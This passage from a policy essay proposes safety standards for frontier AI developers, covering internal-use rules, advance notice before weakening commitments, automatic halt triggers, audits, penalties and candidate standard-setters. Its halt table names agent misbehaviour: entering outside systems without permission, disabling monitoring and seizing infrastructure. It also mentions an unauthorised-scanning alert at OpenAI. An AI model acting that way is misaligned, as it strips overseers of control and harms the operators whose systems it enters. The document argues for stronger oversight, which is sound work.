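| Weakening a commitment | Publish the change and the reasons 60 days ahead, and keep the old rule for models already in training or use | Board |
| Halt | Stop the run if an agent enters an outside system without permission, disables monitoring or takes control of infrastructure | Any on-call responder can stop it; the head of safety and a board member must both approve a restart |

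Evaluators should define the activities in the rule on internal use, or a company could reach 95 per cent by merging a badly monitored activity with a well-monitored one. The required tests also need a pass mark. Delaney and colleagues suggest that internal use should not add meaningfully to the risk from AI systems and other tools that are already public. That is reasonable for one model, but the baseline rises with each release. If every new model could be 5 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth could be 63 per cent riskier than the starting point. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies could use a rival's weak practices to justify their own. A standard could avoid both problems by setting the baseline as of a fixed date and changing it only after a public review.

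The draft notice rule would require a company to publish a weaker policy before adopting it, whereas SB 53 allows publication up to 30 days afterward. The version of Anthropic's policy that made its pause commitment depend on rivals took effect on 24 February 2026, the day wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview began. The timing may have been a coincidence, but under the draft rule the older policy would have continued to apply to that model. A company could still strengthen a commitment immediately, and an auditor could approve a faster change if the old commitment proved unworkable.

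Even a small chance of a serious incident can justify an automatic halt, though false alarms would waste time and companies may object to that. Suppose a one-day halt costs $1 million and would prevent an incident that would otherwise cost $100 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of the incident is above 1 per cent. If the company would bear only $10 million of the damage, it would want to wait until the chance reached 10 per cent. The triggers should therefore reflect the total harm, which is a good reason not to let each company set its own.

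Clear triggers would also help staff who must decide quickly. If a standard had listed unauthorised scanning as a trigger, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have needed to judge how serious the June alert was.

Someone also has to check that executives respect these rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests an audit team inside the company that reports directly to the board. It would examine release decisions, the channels staff use to escalate concerns, and the controls on who can override whom. Gomez and colleagues think such reviews cost relatively little and cause few delays. Internal auditors still depend on the company for their jobs, so outside auditors should also count the halts and read the written dissents.

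The penalty for a breach should depend on how serious and deliberate it was. For a missed deadline, a public notice and 30 days to fix the problem may be enough. A company that hides an incident could lose its certification. That could also cost it government contracts if procurement rules included audit requirements, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If a company refused to halt a dangerous training run, only a government could force it to stop.

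Companies can adopt the disclosure rules and the conduct rules at different times. Most of the disclosure rules would put a company at little disadvantage even if its rivals ignored them, so it could adopt them now. Restraint would put it at a greater disadvantage if it acted alone. The most burdensome conduct rules could take effect once an auditor had confirmed that, say, five of the six leading developers were ready to follow them. Requiring all six would give each one a veto.

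### Who could write and enforce it

| Candidate | What it has produced | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical reports, including one on cyber thresholds | Detailed knowledge of current practice | Members would be writing rules for themselves |
| Formal standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | Open process and international recognition | Slow; no thresholds for frontier models |
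| Government institutes | Model tests, many before release | Technical staff and access to secret information | Depend on voluntary access and political priorities |
| Overseer of auditors | Nothing yet | Could punish careless auditors | Needs a government to create it and a reason for companies to hire auditors |

The Frontier Model Forum has the clearest view of what developers can do today. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The report describes an "emerging industry consensus" on thresholds, tests and safeguards, drawn from discussions among the member companies. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* aims to develop common approaches to such thresholds. This is valuable groundwork, but a consensus among companies will tend to exclude any rule that one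 of them strongly dislikes. The Forum's consensus also leaves out xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers.

Large companies could use a standard to protect themselves, either by keeping it weak or by making it too expensive for newcomers to meet. Limiting developers to a third of the votes on the standard would help with both problems, especially if small developers held some of those votes.

Formal standards bodies such as ISO have more open procedures, but they often take about three years to produce a standard. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days, or about ten in that time. Formal bodies are better suited to rules that change slowly, such as how to record an incident or handle a confidential document.

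Government institutes have more practical experience of testing. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. In 2025, the US government refocused the centre on national security, including hidden flaws in rival countries' AI systems. That work is important, but the change shows how quickly an institute's priorities can shift. An institute that relies on companies' cooperation would also find it awkward to punish them.

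An overseer of auditors would monitor the auditors and leave them to inspect the companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would write audit standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want someone to fund public assessments of audit quality. This might do the most to prevent box-ticking, because an auditor that approved everything would risk losing business. The PCAOB's recent budget cut suggests that such a body would also need secure funding.

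No one candidate is well suited to every task. Researchers and the Forum could draft the technical rules, an institute could test them on real models, and an overseer could make sure auditors apply them properly. A law would still have to require the audits, as Illinois has begun to do.

Any of these bodies could lock in the wrong rules by acting too early. Singer and colleagues point out that acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. But some parts of a standard become outdated faster than others. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model become outdated quickly, those about security systems more slowly, and those about who makes decisions most slowly. A standard could therefore put its rules on incidents, redactions, staff reports and halts in a stable core, and its lists of tests and monitoring thresholds in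 an annex that expires every six months unless the standard-setter renews it.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers might do no more than a standard requires. Auditors could discourage this by reporting a company's practices that exceed the standard, and the standard-setter could add the best of those practices to the next annex.

Developers outside the agreement are a harder problem. Governments and large customers could refuse to buy from companies that do not follow the standard, which would put pressure on a company that sells mainly to businesses. This would matter much less to DeepSeek, which gives its model weights away. Outsiders also cannot see what DeepSeek's staff do with unreleased models, so if American developers made their restraint depend on DeepSeek's, they would probably need an agreement between the American and Chinese governments to check whether DeepSeek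 was complying.
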